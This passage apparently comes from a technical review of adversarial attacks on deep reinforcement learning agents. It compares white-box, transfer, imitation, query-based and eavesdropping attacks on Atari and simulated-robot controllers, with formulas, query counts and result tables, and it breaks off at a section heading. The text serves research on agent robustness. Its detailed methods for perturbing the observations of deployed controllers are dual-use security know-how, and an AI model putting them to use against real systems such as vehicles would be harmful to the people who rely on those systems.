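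That is a high rate of transfer, but it does not show how much the shared memory contributed. Measuring that would require a third DQN of the same design, trained on its own games. If 70% of the perturbations also worked on that network, the shared data would not have helped the attacker. With only 100 observations, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a fairly large effect of the shared data. Many of the networks were also still poor players when tested, since this DQN needed about 1.5 million training iterations to win 51% of its games.

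Behzadan and Munir did not measure returns in this test, so we cannot work out the gap in damage from the 70% figure. If success on 70% of frames is enough to make the victim lose nearly every point, the gap would be close to zero. But if the attack without the weights fails mainly on the frames just before the ball arrives, it could lose most of its effect.

(They did measure rewards in a separate experiment, where the attacker perturbed observations while the victim was still learning. That attack changes the weights the victim ends up with, so it says little about victims that have finished training.)

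### Controllers that fail in one direction only

The Atari curves pool results across surrogates, so they don't show whether attacks transfer equally well in both directions between two algorithms. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested pretrained controllers from a public library and found that attacks on simulated robots can transfer much better in one direction than the other.

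Xiong and colleagues' attack moves the robot itself rather than perturbing its observations. The attacker takes a safe run, picks a moment in it and shifts the robot's true state (positions, angles and velocities) by up to ε in each dimension. The controller then continues from there. If the robot later breaks a safety rule, the shifted state counts as adversarial. Hopper, a one-legged robot, breaks the rule when its body drops too low or tips too far. They searched for such states with Bayesian optimization, a method that tries a few dozen shifts and uses the outcomes to choose the next ones. The search requires running the controller but not access to its weights.

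They then started other controllers for the same robot from the states they had found and counted how many of those controllers also failed. In their matrix, each row is the controller on which they found the states and each column is the controller they tested. For Hopper, the results include these four:

| Adversarial states found on | Controller tested | Share of states that also made it fail |
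|---|---|---|
| PPO | A2C | 98% |
| TRPO | A2C | 97% |
| A2C | PPO | 13% |
| TRPO | PPO | 23% |

An attacker who develops attacks on the PPO controller can defeat the A2C controller almost every time, but one who develops them on A2C mostly fails against PPO. The average of the two directions, about 56%, is far from the result in either.

The matrix doesn't show why. One likely reason is that the A2C controller is easier to knock over. When Xiong and colleagues shifted states at random around each controller's own runs, A2C failed in 1.29% of cases and PPO in 0.41%. But both rates are far below 98%, so fragility to small random shifts can't be the whole explanation. The starting points may matter more. A2C may never reach some states near PPO's runs on its own, and it might fall from them even without the attacker's shift. Starting A2C from PPO's unshifted states would test this, but the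 matrix doesn't include that control.

Transfer also varies between robots. At least 78% of the states found on an Ant controller trained with DDPG worked on every other Ant controller, whereas states found on a HalfCheetah controller trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, another algorithm for continuous actions) transferred poorly to all the other HalfCheetah controllers.

These percentages are not shares of white-box damage, because the study has no attacker with the weights to compare against. The matrix shows 100% wherever a controller is tested on its own states only because the search kept the states that had made it fail. A failure also ends the run whether it comes early or late, so the same percentage could go with a large or small loss of return. The study does establish that transfer between algorithms can depend greatly on the choice of surrogate and victim. If Huang and colleagues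 had reported every pair separately, their ordering might have had exceptions.

### Changing one thing at a time

To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing each of the weights, the architecture, the algorithm and the training data, an experimenter would have to change one of them and hold the others fixed. Pan and colleagues came closest. Besides randomizing all the features of the surrogates at once, they tested each feature in a separate experiment, and they measured returns. Attacks transferred strongly and consistently to victims with a different number of layers (two, three or four), which suggests that an attacker loses little by guessing the depth wrong. Not knowing the reward function weakened the attacks more.

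Pan and colleagues got less consistent results when they withheld the algorithm. On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.2, an attack network trained against a SAC agent did more damage to a DDPG victim than one trained against a DDPG agent, so knowing the algorithm was a disadvantage in that case. They guess that SAC explores better and so exposes more weaknesses to the attacker during training. Training one attack network against DDPG, SAC and a third algorithm together did not always help, which is some evidence against the idea that an attacker can make up for not knowing the algorithm by training against several. They call transfer between algorithms strong in one passage and not very stable in another, though both could be true of different pairs of algorithms.

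But the networks in those tests changed along with the algorithm. The SAC networks had 256 units per hidden layer, the DDPG networks 128 and the PPO networks 64, and the activation functions also differed. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture for every algorithm. Neither experiment varied the random seed or the training data on its own.

More recent work controls better for differences between agents but doesn't compare these attacks with ones that use the attacked agent's weights. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and practice inside it. The agents had the same model size, training budget and basic structure, and differed mainly in the loss that shapes how they represent images. On Reacher Easy, a task where a simulated arm has to touch a target, perturbations computed on one agent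 reduced the scores of the other three.

The damage depended heavily on the surrogate. The average drop was about 0.76 to 0.77 on every victim when the attacker used Dreamer-InfoNCE as the surrogate, and only 0.55 to 0.56 when it used the original Dreamer. These figures are averages over six perturbation budgets, including zero, and measure the shortfall from a perfect score of 1,000, so an agent that scores below 1,000 without an attack already shows a small drop. Zhang, Tan and colleagues omitted the cases where surrogate and victim are the same agent, so their transfer results show which surrogates work well but not how much more damage an attacker would do with the victim's own weights.

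*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer between four agents that detect network intrusions. Some pairs of agents differ only in their algorithm or only in the size of their neural network. The paper reports how many attacks the detectors missed rather than the agents' returns.

| Experiment | Training data | Architecture | Algorithm | Outcome measured |
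|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, across policies | different | same | same | return |
| Huang and colleagues, across algorithms | different | same | different | return |
| Behzadan and Munir | same | similar | same | effect on single decisions |
| Xiong and colleagues | different | not controlled | different | safety failures |
| Pan and colleagues, network depth | different | different | same | return |
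| Pan and colleagues, algorithm | different | different | different | return |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues | different | nearly the same | different image loss | return |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | same dataset | same in some pairs | same in some pairs | missed intrusions |

Training data is the least understood item, because no row combines shared data with a measurement of return over whole games or robot runs. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports that attacks built from recordings of another trained controller raised the victim's safety cost about as much as attacks built from recordings of the victim, with a median ratio of 1.03 over 11 pairs of controllers. That suggests data specific to the victim helps little, but the evidence is weaker than the ratio implies. Attacks built from the victim's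 own recordings beat random perturbations of matched size in only 19 of 33 settings, and two attacks that barely improve on noise will have a ratio near 1 no matter how useful the data is. Recordings of a trained controller also differ from the experience it learned from.

As of 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that varies a reinforcement learning agent's seed, architecture, algorithm and training data one at a time and measures return. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) makes a larger comparison on image classifiers, testing each attack on all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone (the main network that extracts features from the image) or training data. An identical backbone mattered most for one attack, and common pretraining and training data for another. If agents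 behave similarly, how much damage an attacker loses by not knowing the architecture or the training data will depend on the attack.

DQN would be the easiest algorithm to start with, because it learns from stored experience and a second DQN can learn from the same store, as in Behzadan and Munir's experiment. Adding a DQN that collects its own experience, and using every surrogate to attack the target throughout whole games, would give the missing comparison. A3C and TRPO are harder because they learn from what the current policy has just done, so two such agents can share training data only if they also behave alike throughout training.

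## Transfer, imitation and query attacks on the same agents

An attacker who trains a surrogate independently of the victim learns nothing specific to that agent. One who can run the victim on chosen inputs can copy it or measure its gradient directly. Xiao and colleagues compared these attacks with white-box FGSM on the same trained agents. The 2019 version of their paper covers all the attacks but shows the returns under attack only in figures. The 2022 conference version gives the returns in tables but omits the imitation attack and the comparison of architectures.

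The victims were DQN agents on Pong, Enduro (an Atari racing game) and the driving simulator TORCS, and DDPG agents on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper. Observations were scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limits for every attack were 0.005 and 0.01 on the Atari games and the robots, and 0.05 and 0.1 on TORCS.

The transfer and imitation attacks used surrogates with the victim's architecture and surrogates with a different one. The difference was small. The two TORCS networks have identical convolutional layers, but one has two fully connected layers after them and the other has three. The two Atari networks differ only in their number of filters. An attacker whose surrogate has a completely different design might do worse.

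### Copying the victim or measuring its gradient

In the imitation attack on a DQN victim, the attacker feeds it observations and records the Q-value of every action. The attacker then trains a surrogate to minimize

L = Σ p_V · ln(p_V / p_S), with p_V = softmax(q_V / τ) and p_S = softmax(q_S)

where q_V are the victim's Q-values, q_S the surrogate's, and the sum runs over all actions and all recorded observations. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The temperature τ controls how sharply the victim's probabilities favor its best actions. Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16 at τ = 1, but 0.73, 0.27 and almost zero at τ = 0.1. After training, the attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate as in a transfer attack.

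In the finite-difference attack, the attacker raises one input number by a small δ and runs the victim, lowers it by δ and runs the victim again, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two inputs:

∂L/∂sᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

Here eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Measuring on both sides cancels the largest source of error. For example, the slope of x³ at x = 1 is 3, and with δ = 0.1 the two-sided formula gives 3.01 while a one-sided difference gives 3.31. Once the attacker has estimated every slope, it uses them in FGSM in place of the true gradient.

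In the finite-difference attack, the attacker picks the action with the lowest Q-value and shifts the observation to move the victim towards it. For DQN, the loss is the cross-entropy between the victim's action probabilities and that target, and for DDPG it is the squared distance between the victim's action and the target. Huang and colleagues' FGSM loss only makes the victim's favored action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it. The white-box attack reproduces theirs, so it may differ from the finite-difference attack in its aim as well as in its access to the victim.

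Two queries for every input number is a lot when the input is an image. Adaptive sampling reduces the cost in four steps:

1. Choose some pixels at random and measure their slopes.
2. Keep the pixels whose slopes exceed a threshold in absolute value.
3. Measure the slopes of their neighbors.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the neighbors, for a set number of rounds.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this method finds more steep pixels per query than random sampling if a steep pixel's neighbor is more likely to be steep than a random pixel. This condition is weak, because if 10% of all pixels are steep, it only requires that more than 10% of steep pixels' neighbors are steep. Convolutional networks process an image in patches, so steep pixels probably do cluster.

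The gradient-alignment ratio ρ shows how much the attacker loses by estimating the slopes. The estimated slope of an unmeasured pixel is zero, so FGSM does not change that pixel. If the signs of the measured slopes are right, ρ is the measured pixels' share of the total slope.

Finally, the attacker can compute one perturbation and reuse it. They average the gradient over the first k frames, take the signs of that average, and add the same pattern to every later frame. A variant that needs less computation uses only the 20% of those k frames in which the Q-values vary most between actions, because a wrong action there should lose the most reward.

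### The ranking on TORCS

In the 2019 experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that finite-difference attacks and imitation attacks, with either surrogate architecture, did more damage on TORCS than transfer attacks. They also used the victim's weights to train a network that outputs perturbations. These perturbations did more damage and caused more crashes than white-box FGSM.

The 2022 tables allow a calculation of the retained share. Without an attack, the victim earned 571.4 over the first 500 frames.

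| Attack on TORCS | Queries per frame | Return at ε = 0.05 | Retained share | Return at ε = 0.1 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | has the weights | 5.8 | 1 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Transfer | 0 | 45.2 | 0.93 | 18.6 | 0.98 |
| Full finite differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 0.99 | 14.9 | 0.98 |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 0.62 | 22.3 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive sampling, 20 rounds | about 2,000 | 89.8 | 0.85 | 23.6 | 0.97 |
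| Adaptive sampling, 40 rounds | about 3,500 | 43.2 | 0.93 | 18.9 | 0.98 |

Full finite-difference attacks beat transfer attacks at both budgets, but attacks with fewer queries did not. At ε = 0.05, adaptive sampling needed 40 rounds, or about 3,500 queries per frame, to match a transfer attack that used a surrogate and made no queries to the victim.

Doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 did not lower the white-box return, so that attack had probably done nearly all the damage it could at 0.05. At 0.1, the table shows little difference between the methods. The ten-round attack does 97% as much damage as the white-box attack, even though it measures only about 620 of 7,056 pixels. At 0.05 it does 62% as much, and that share would probably be lower still at the budgets that Xiao and colleagues used on the other agents.

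The damage depends on more than the size of the perturbations. When one random pattern was added to every frame after the first 10 or 60, the victim earned between 582 and 604, slightly more than without an attack. This control is a little too weak, though, because the noise was drawn from a uniform distribution. If the perturbation limit ε sets the range of that distribution, the noise moves a pixel by only half of ε on average, while FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε.

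### Four more environments

| Environment | ε | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transfer | Finite differences | Reused perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
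| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 | 1,844 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 1,719 |

The reused perturbation comes from 12 of the first 60 frames, with 100 rounds of adaptive sampling.

The TORCS ranking does not carry over to other environments. Transfer did more damage than finite differences on Pong and HalfCheetah at both budgets, less on Enduro, and about the same on Hopper. Across all five environments and both budgets, transfer did 93% to 127% of the white-box damage. Taken at face value, this means that having the weights gives an attacker almost no advantage.

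But in every environment except HalfCheetah, doubling the budget barely changed the white-box return. Those comparisons all seem to come from the saturated part of the curve, where the episode model predicts a small gap between white-box and black-box attacks. Xiao and colleagues would have had to test budgets well below 0.005 to find out whether access to the weights matters on Pong.

HalfCheetah at 0.005 is the only setting with clear room for the attacks to differ. Oddly, transfer did 27% more damage there than the white-box attack, and finite differences did 57% less. Too few queries can't explain the finite-difference result, because the standard HalfCheetah observation has 17 numbers and 34 queries measure the slope for every one. The different losses might explain it, or it might be chance, since the table lists one number per attack with no measure of spread.

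The episode lengths are also a problem. The 2022 table lists its returns as totals over the first 500 frames, but the HalfCheetah and Hopper scores without an attack match those that the 2019 version gives for whole episodes of 1,000 steps. The robots' figures therefore probably cover whole episodes. A full Enduro episode lasted 16,634 frames and earned 1,308, so the table shows what each attack does in only the first 3% of that game.

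The clearest evidence that access to the weights helps an attacker comes from a physical test. Xiao and colleagues trained a DQN agent to steer a small Anki Vector robot by camera. They computed patches meant to make it choose a bad action, printed them, and mounted them at five positions in the robot's view, with 50 viewing angles. The white-box patch succeeded more often than one computed from queries at every position, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Averaged over the five positions, the white-box patch succeeded 43% of the time and the query-based patch 36%, or 0.84 times as often. Neither average is close to 0% or 100%, so saturation can't have shrunk the gap much. However, these are rates of wrong decisions, which don't directly measure lost reward.

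### What the queries cost

The figure of 14,112 queries is 84 × 84 × 2, or two for each pixel of one image. But according to the appendix of the 2019 version, the Atari networks take four channels and the TORCS network takes 12, probably four color frames. Two queries for each input value would add up to 56,448 queries per step on Atari and 169,344 on TORCS.

Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The attacker may have shifted each pixel in all channels together, which gives the sum of the slopes. That would take fewer queries, but the attack could not then raise a pixel in one channel and lower it in another, as white-box FGSM can. Or the attacker may have perturbed only one channel. If neither is true, the published counts for full finite differences are too low by a factor of 12 on TORCS and 4 on Atari.

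Even at the published rate, attacking 500 frames one by one takes about 7.1 million queries, and Xiao and colleagues describe the method as too slow for real time. Reusing a perturbation takes far fewer queries. The totals below are for TORCS at ε = 0.05 and multiply their query count per image by the number of frames.

| Frames used to estimate the perturbation | Total queries | Return |
|---|---|---|
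| Every frame, each with its own perturbation | 7,056,000 | 11.9 |
| First 60 | 846,720 | 27.4 |
| 12 of the first 60, largest variation in Q-values | 169,344 | 30.3 |
| 12 of the first 60, smallest variation in Q-values | 169,344 | 302.5 |
| 12 of the first 60, largest variation, 100 rounds of adaptive sampling | about 71,000 | 28.7 |
| First 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 |
| 2 of the first 10, largest variation in Q-values | 28,224 | 400.8 |

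Choosing frames by their Q-values works far better than choosing the opposite ones. It still seems worse than using the first ten frames, which took fewer queries than the 12 selected ones and led to a lower return. Part of that difference may arise because the victim drives undisturbed for 50 frames longer when the attacker waits for frame 60. When the attacker had the victim's weights, a pattern from the first ten frames lowered the return to 8.6, and the query-based version did less than a point worse.

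In the 2019 figures, ten frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, but on Enduro a pattern from the first 160 frames did more damage than one from the first 10 or 60. An attacker would have to find the right number for each game by testing on whole episodes, and the query counts don't include those trials.

How much the seven million queries matter depends on where the victim agent runs. Xiao and colleagues consider two situations, a vendor that ships an executable copy of the agent and an online service. An attacker with a private copy needs only computing time to make the queries. An online service could limit the number of requests or detect thousands of nearly identical images.

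### What the queries return

These attackers see more than the victim's moves. The imitation loss uses the Q-value of every action, and so does the choice of the worst action in the finite-difference attack. If the victim returned only its chosen action, nearly every estimated slope would be zero, the same flat-loss problem that Huang and colleagues solved with a softmax. (The 2022 version prints an argmax in front of its softmax, which would bring the problem back, so the attack presumably used the probabilities themselves.)

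A DDPG agent consists of an actor, which picks the action, and a critic, which estimates Q-values during training. In the attack as Xiao and colleagues define it, the attacker picks the target action by its Q-value and therefore has to query the critic. But a finished controller needs only the actor, so a vendor has no reason to ship the critic. An attacker who could query only the actor would need another way to choose a harmful target, such as training a critic on the same task.

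### Changing a few pixels

Query attacks need far fewer queries when the attacker changes very little of the image. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) let the attacker change one to ten pixels of a frame, each to any brightness, and only in selected frames. They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR (another actor-critic method) on six Atari games, all with the same network architecture, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

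The attacker reads the victim's action probabilities, or softmaxed Q-values for DQN, and searches for pixels that maximize

D̃ = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action)

Any positive value means that the victim's top-ranked action has changed, so the search can stop. The search is a genetic algorithm that starts with ten random candidates, keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and stops after 400 evaluations if none has succeeded. The attacker acts only when the victim is confident, meaning that the normalized entropy of its action probabilities is low (0 is complete certainty, and 1 means all actions are equally likely). In Pong, the victim tends to be most confident when the ball is close to its paddle, which is when a mistake loses a point.

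On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 lowered the DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7, a drop of 94% if zero is the floor. The player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, which helps explain why so few frames suffice. The search takes at most about 2,400 queries in total, a tiny fraction of the number Xiao and colleagues' attacker uses. The attacker also checks the victim's output once per frame to judge its confidence. On Qbert, changing two pixels per attacked frame lowered the DQN agent's return from 10,000 to zero, although that experiment attacked many more frames.

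This attacker can also reuse perturbations across frames. When Qu and colleagues added the best perturbation from the previous attacked frame to the starting candidates, the search usually succeeded much faster, and sometimes the old perturbation worked without any search.

Qu and colleagues' limit is of a different kind from an ℓ∞ limit, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Turning one pixel from black to white is 100 times the largest change that Xiao and colleagues allowed on Atari. Under the ℓ1 norm, the same change has size 1, while Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attacker could change each frame by up to about 28 at ε = 0.001. Qu and colleagues also ran no white-box attack under their own limits. Their results show that a query-based attacker can do severe damage with few queries, but not how much more damage an attacker with the weights would do.

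### Query attacks since 2025

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the 2017 Atari experiment, ran both white-box and black-box attacks on the same victims in *SEBA*. The victims were agents that control simulated robots from images. The paper mainly studies a trained adversary, but it also tests two query-based methods from image classification. SimBA tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that help the attack, and Square Attack does the same with random square patches. The white-box attacks were Carlini and Wagner's and PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes repeated small gradient steps within the perturbation limit. That limit was an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, for all the attacks, and the returns are averages over ten random seeds.

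| Task | No attack | PGD (white-box) | Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | SimBA (400 queries per step) | Square (202 queries per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 183 | 52 | 183 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 439 | 69 | 752 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 134 | 33 | 258 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 332 | 3 | 871 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 652 |

SimBA did more damage than PGD on four of the five tasks, by margins well beyond the reported spread, and the two were nearly equal on Hopper Stand. SimBA's retained share ranges from 1.00 to 1.46. Square Attack, with the same kind of access and about half the queries, has a retained share from zero to 0.95. On Reacher Hard, SimBA destroyed the agent's performance, while Square Attack had no effect. The choice of method matters more on these tasks than whether the attacker has the weights.

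An attacker with the weights could also run SimBA, so the negative gap only means that PGD, as Huang, Jin and colleagues set it up with 20 passes through the victim per step, was far from the strongest white-box attack on these agents. SimBA's 400 queries are also few compared with the more than 42,000 that finite differences would need for an observation of 3 × 84 × 84 numbers. The attacker in this study sees only actions, but they are continuous, so even a small change to the image can shift them measurably. Hiding the internal values therefore protects a robot controller less than it protects an Atari agent.

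*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also compares imitation without Q-values directly with a white-box attack, on teams of cooperating agents. The imitation attacker trains a surrogate on the observations and actions from 5,000 environment steps. Both attackers take ten gradient steps under the same ℓ∞ limit to make the best action less likely, and each result covers 50 episodes. The returns appear mostly as curves, so it is hard to calculate exactly what share of the white-box damage the imitation attack achieved. The imitation attack was a weak baseline, however. In six of ten tasks from a food-gathering game, an attack that used no surrogate and no record of actions did at least as much damage. A surrogate trained on so little data may be a poor copy, and the same attacker might do considerably better with the Q-values that Xiao and colleagues'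 attacker could read.

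## Attackers who only watch the agent

Some attackers can neither read the weights nor run the victim on inputs of their choice. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent picks an action and returns it on a separate channel. An attacker who breaks into the image link can read and alter the images, but the action channel may be encrypted, and the attacker may have no simulator for training a surrogate. Such an attacker has to build a surrogate from whatever it can record.

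### What each signal is worth

Inkawhich and colleagues define four levels of eavesdropping. At every level, the attacker can see and alter the states (game screens) but has no access to the environment. The levels differ in whether the attacker also sees the victim's rewards, the victim's actions, both or neither. For each level, the researchers train a network on a prediction task that can be learned from the available signals, then use FGSM on that network to compute perturbations.

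| Signals the attacker sees | Stand-in | What it predicts | Damage compared with an ordinary transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | "psychic" | the next frame | less in most games, about equal on Breakout |
| States and rewards | "assessor" | the discounted sum of future rewards | generally needs a larger ε to match |
| States and actions | "imitator" | the victim's action | about equal in all four games |
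| States, rewards and actions | any of these, plus a timing model | which moments matter most | fewer frames attacked |

They expect a stand-in network that does a related task on the same screens to rely on the same objects as the victim, so its loss should be steep in the same places. Ideally, the stand-in's gradient would point in the same direction as the victim's. Its length doesn't matter, because neither FGSM nor its ℓ2 version uses it.

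As in Huang and colleagues' attack, the imitator's own top action serves as the label. But a network that predicts a number has zero loss against its own output, and so no gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant c to the output and use the result as the label. For the assessor, whose loss is quadratic close to its minimum, this gives

∇L = (V − (V + c))∇V = −c∇V

where V is the predicted value of the screen. Raising this loss lowers V, so the attack makes the screen look less promising to the assessor. The same trick makes the psychic predict a darker next frame, at least if every pixel gets the same constant. That is a strange thing to aim for, and any damage it does must come from the two networks' shared reliance on certain pixels.

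Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They altered every frame, tested five perturbation limits (ε) under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and averaged returns over ten episodes. Their illustrations of perturbed Pong screens use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 and an ℓ2 limit of 2.4. They trained all the agents with random noise added to the screens, because ordinary agents lost a lot of reward from small random noise alone.

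To train the stand-ins, an attacker would have to record roughly 5.3 million steps of the agent's play, which is about 100 hours at the usual Atari rate of 15 decisions per second. Training ran for 2.5 million updates, and each buffer of 100,000 recorded steps supplied about 47,000 of them, from 30 passes in batches of 64.

The paper publishes its returns as curves, and its comparison includes no white-box attack. Its "upper bound" is a transfer attack using a surrogate with the same design as the victim, trained in the victim's environment. The results therefore rank the signals but don't show what share of a white-box attack's damage an attacker could achieve with each one.

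Actions were the most valuable signal. The imitator matched the surrogate even though Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately gave it a different architecture from the victim's. For these agents, recording what the victim does seems to be about as useful as having the environment and the right architecture. (Saturation may explain some of the agreement.)

Rewards were less useful because they are sparse and vary a lot, which makes the value of a screen hard to predict. In Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine, the assessor also relied less on the submarine than on the objects around it.

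The psychic has to predict everything that moves in the next frame, whether or not it matters to the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute its success on Breakout to the game's predictability. The ball follows fixed rules, so the main unknown in the next frame is where the victim will move its paddle, and predicting the frame is close to predicting the victim's action. In Pong, the psychic also has to predict how the opponent's paddle will move.

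An attacker who sees both rewards and actions can choose when to attack. A version of the psychic predicts the frame that would follow each possible action, and the assessor estimates that frame's value. The attacker acts when the gap between the highest and lowest values, after a softmax, exceeds a threshold. Over 30,000 time steps, this method did markedly more damage than attacking at random moments with the same imitator. It did less damage than an attack timed by a surrogate, but that attack also used the surrogate's gradients, so the difference isn't all due to timing.

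A multi-step attack with momentum was not much better than one-step FGSM. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the stand-in, much as ten-step attacks on image classifiers transferred worse than single-step attacks.

### Predicting the victim's next ten actions

A stand-in can also use the history of the game. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) treats imitation as similar to machine translation. The stand-in takes a sequence of past screens and actions as input and outputs a sequence of future actions. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, architecture or training algorithm and can't access the training environment.

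The attacker records 500 episodes and sets aside a tenth for testing. The network has three branches, which read the past observations, the past actions and the current observation, and it adds their outputs before predicting. To decide how much history to include, the attacker briefly trains a network for each length up to 50 steps, keeps the length with the best accuracy, and then trains that network in full.

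| Game (DQN victim) | Accuracy on the next action | Accuracy on the next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

CartPole is a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, using four sensor readings and two actions.

Zhao and colleagues then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the predictor. Their attacker can alter only the current observation, because it cannot reach frames the victim has already stored. Returns fell as the perturbations grew, with wide variation over 20 runs. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but the Space Invaders agent required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, those perturbations change each pixel by about 0.01 and 0.05. The CartPole results cover victims trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended DQN). Within each game,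 the method of attack made little difference, and random noise lowered returns about as much as FGSM and PGD did.

That result looks much worse for the attacker than what Inkawhich and colleagues found, but differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Inkawhich and colleagues' victims had learned to cope with noise, so random noise was a weaker baseline for the attack to beat. Zhao and colleagues' predictor also takes past actions as input, and the attacker doesn't alter those. If an agent tends to repeat itself, a network can predict its next action from its last few and hardly use the current screen. Such a predictor would be accurate but still give the attack a poor gradient.

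Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks became less effective as an episode went on. They think the predictor fails in situations missing from its training recordings. A competent victim rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how it recovers from them. Once the attack causes a mistake, the victim enters unfamiliar states, where the predictor makes larger errors and the resulting perturbations are less effective. The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where it is called cascading errors: a small mistake takes the learner to a state in which it makes a larger one.

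Suppose a predictor is right 97% of the time in ordinary play and 50% of the time when the victim is in trouble (these numbers are invented). If the attack keeps the victim in trouble for 60% of the episode, the predictor's accuracy during the attack is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 69%. Its accuracy in tests on undisturbed games would still be 97%.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to measure the predictor's accuracy during attacked episodes, then retrain it on recordings of those episodes and see whether the attack stays effective for longer. A real attacker could do the same, because it needs nothing extra to watch the victim during an attack. Without recordings of mistakes, the attacker also has more trouble choosing which wrong action to aim for, since it has never seen the victim take most of them.

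Zhao and colleagues also describe a "time bomb" attack, in which the attacker predicts the agent's next ten actions and perturbs one observation to change an action several steps later. They trained the predictor on a DQN agent and used it against A2C and Rainbow agents on the two Atari games. The attack worked better against A2C than against Rainbow, and better on Space Invaders than on Pong. With an ℓ∞ limit above 0.7, more than 70% of attempts changed the intended action for every agent and game, though a change that large can turn a black pixel nearly white. Zhao and colleagues add that changing the agent's path often did little harm to its score.

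### Identifying the training algorithm first

Huang and colleagues' Atari experiment suggests that a surrogate works better if it shares the victim's training algorithm. An attacker may be able to infer that algorithm from the victim's behavior, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) did in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. Their attacker sees states and actions but no action probabilities. It can't manipulate the states, but it can run the victim in its normal environment and train its own agents there, so it has more access than Inkawhich and colleagues' eavesdropper.

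The attacker trains 50 agents with each of five algorithms, records 50 action sequences from each agent, and trains a recurrent network to recognize the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. On CartPole, the network was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognized 99% of the PPO sequences and 95% of the DQN sequences, but only 54% of those from ACER, which is an actor-critic method like PPO. Accuracy was higher on Pong.

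The 82.4% may be too high. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, so most agents probably contributed to both the training set and the test set, and the classifier might have learned to recognize individual agents. This is less worrying because average accuracy was still between 71.6% and 80% against newly trained agents with a different learning rate, twice as many training steps or an extra layer.

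After picking an algorithm, the attacker trains a copy of the victim with generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to tell the victim's behavior from the copy's, and the copy learns to fool it. The attacker repeats this until the copy earns as much reward as the victim. Copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely earned as much reward as the victim.

Chen and colleagues computed 1,000 FGSM perturbations per surrogate on Pong, with ε = 0.15, and averaged the results over three repetitions. More perturbations fooled the victim when the surrogate was a copy trained with the victim's algorithm than when it was an agent trained with another algorithm. They call the improvement significant and chart it, but don't state its size. They also measured how many perturbations succeeded rather than how much return the victim lost.

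The improvement also can't be attributed to algorithm identification alone. The successful surrogate used the right algorithm and had learned from the victim's behavior, while the baseline surrogates had neither advantage. Testing an independently trained agent with the right algorithm would separate the two effects. The attacker already has such agents for all five algorithms, so it could also try each one instead of identifying the victim's algorithm, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

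Most later work has studied other kinds of attack. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes model extraction attacks on reinforcement learning agents as still limited, and one of the newer methods it covers, Stealthy Imitation, requires querying the agent.

### Recorded demonstrations and a physical robot

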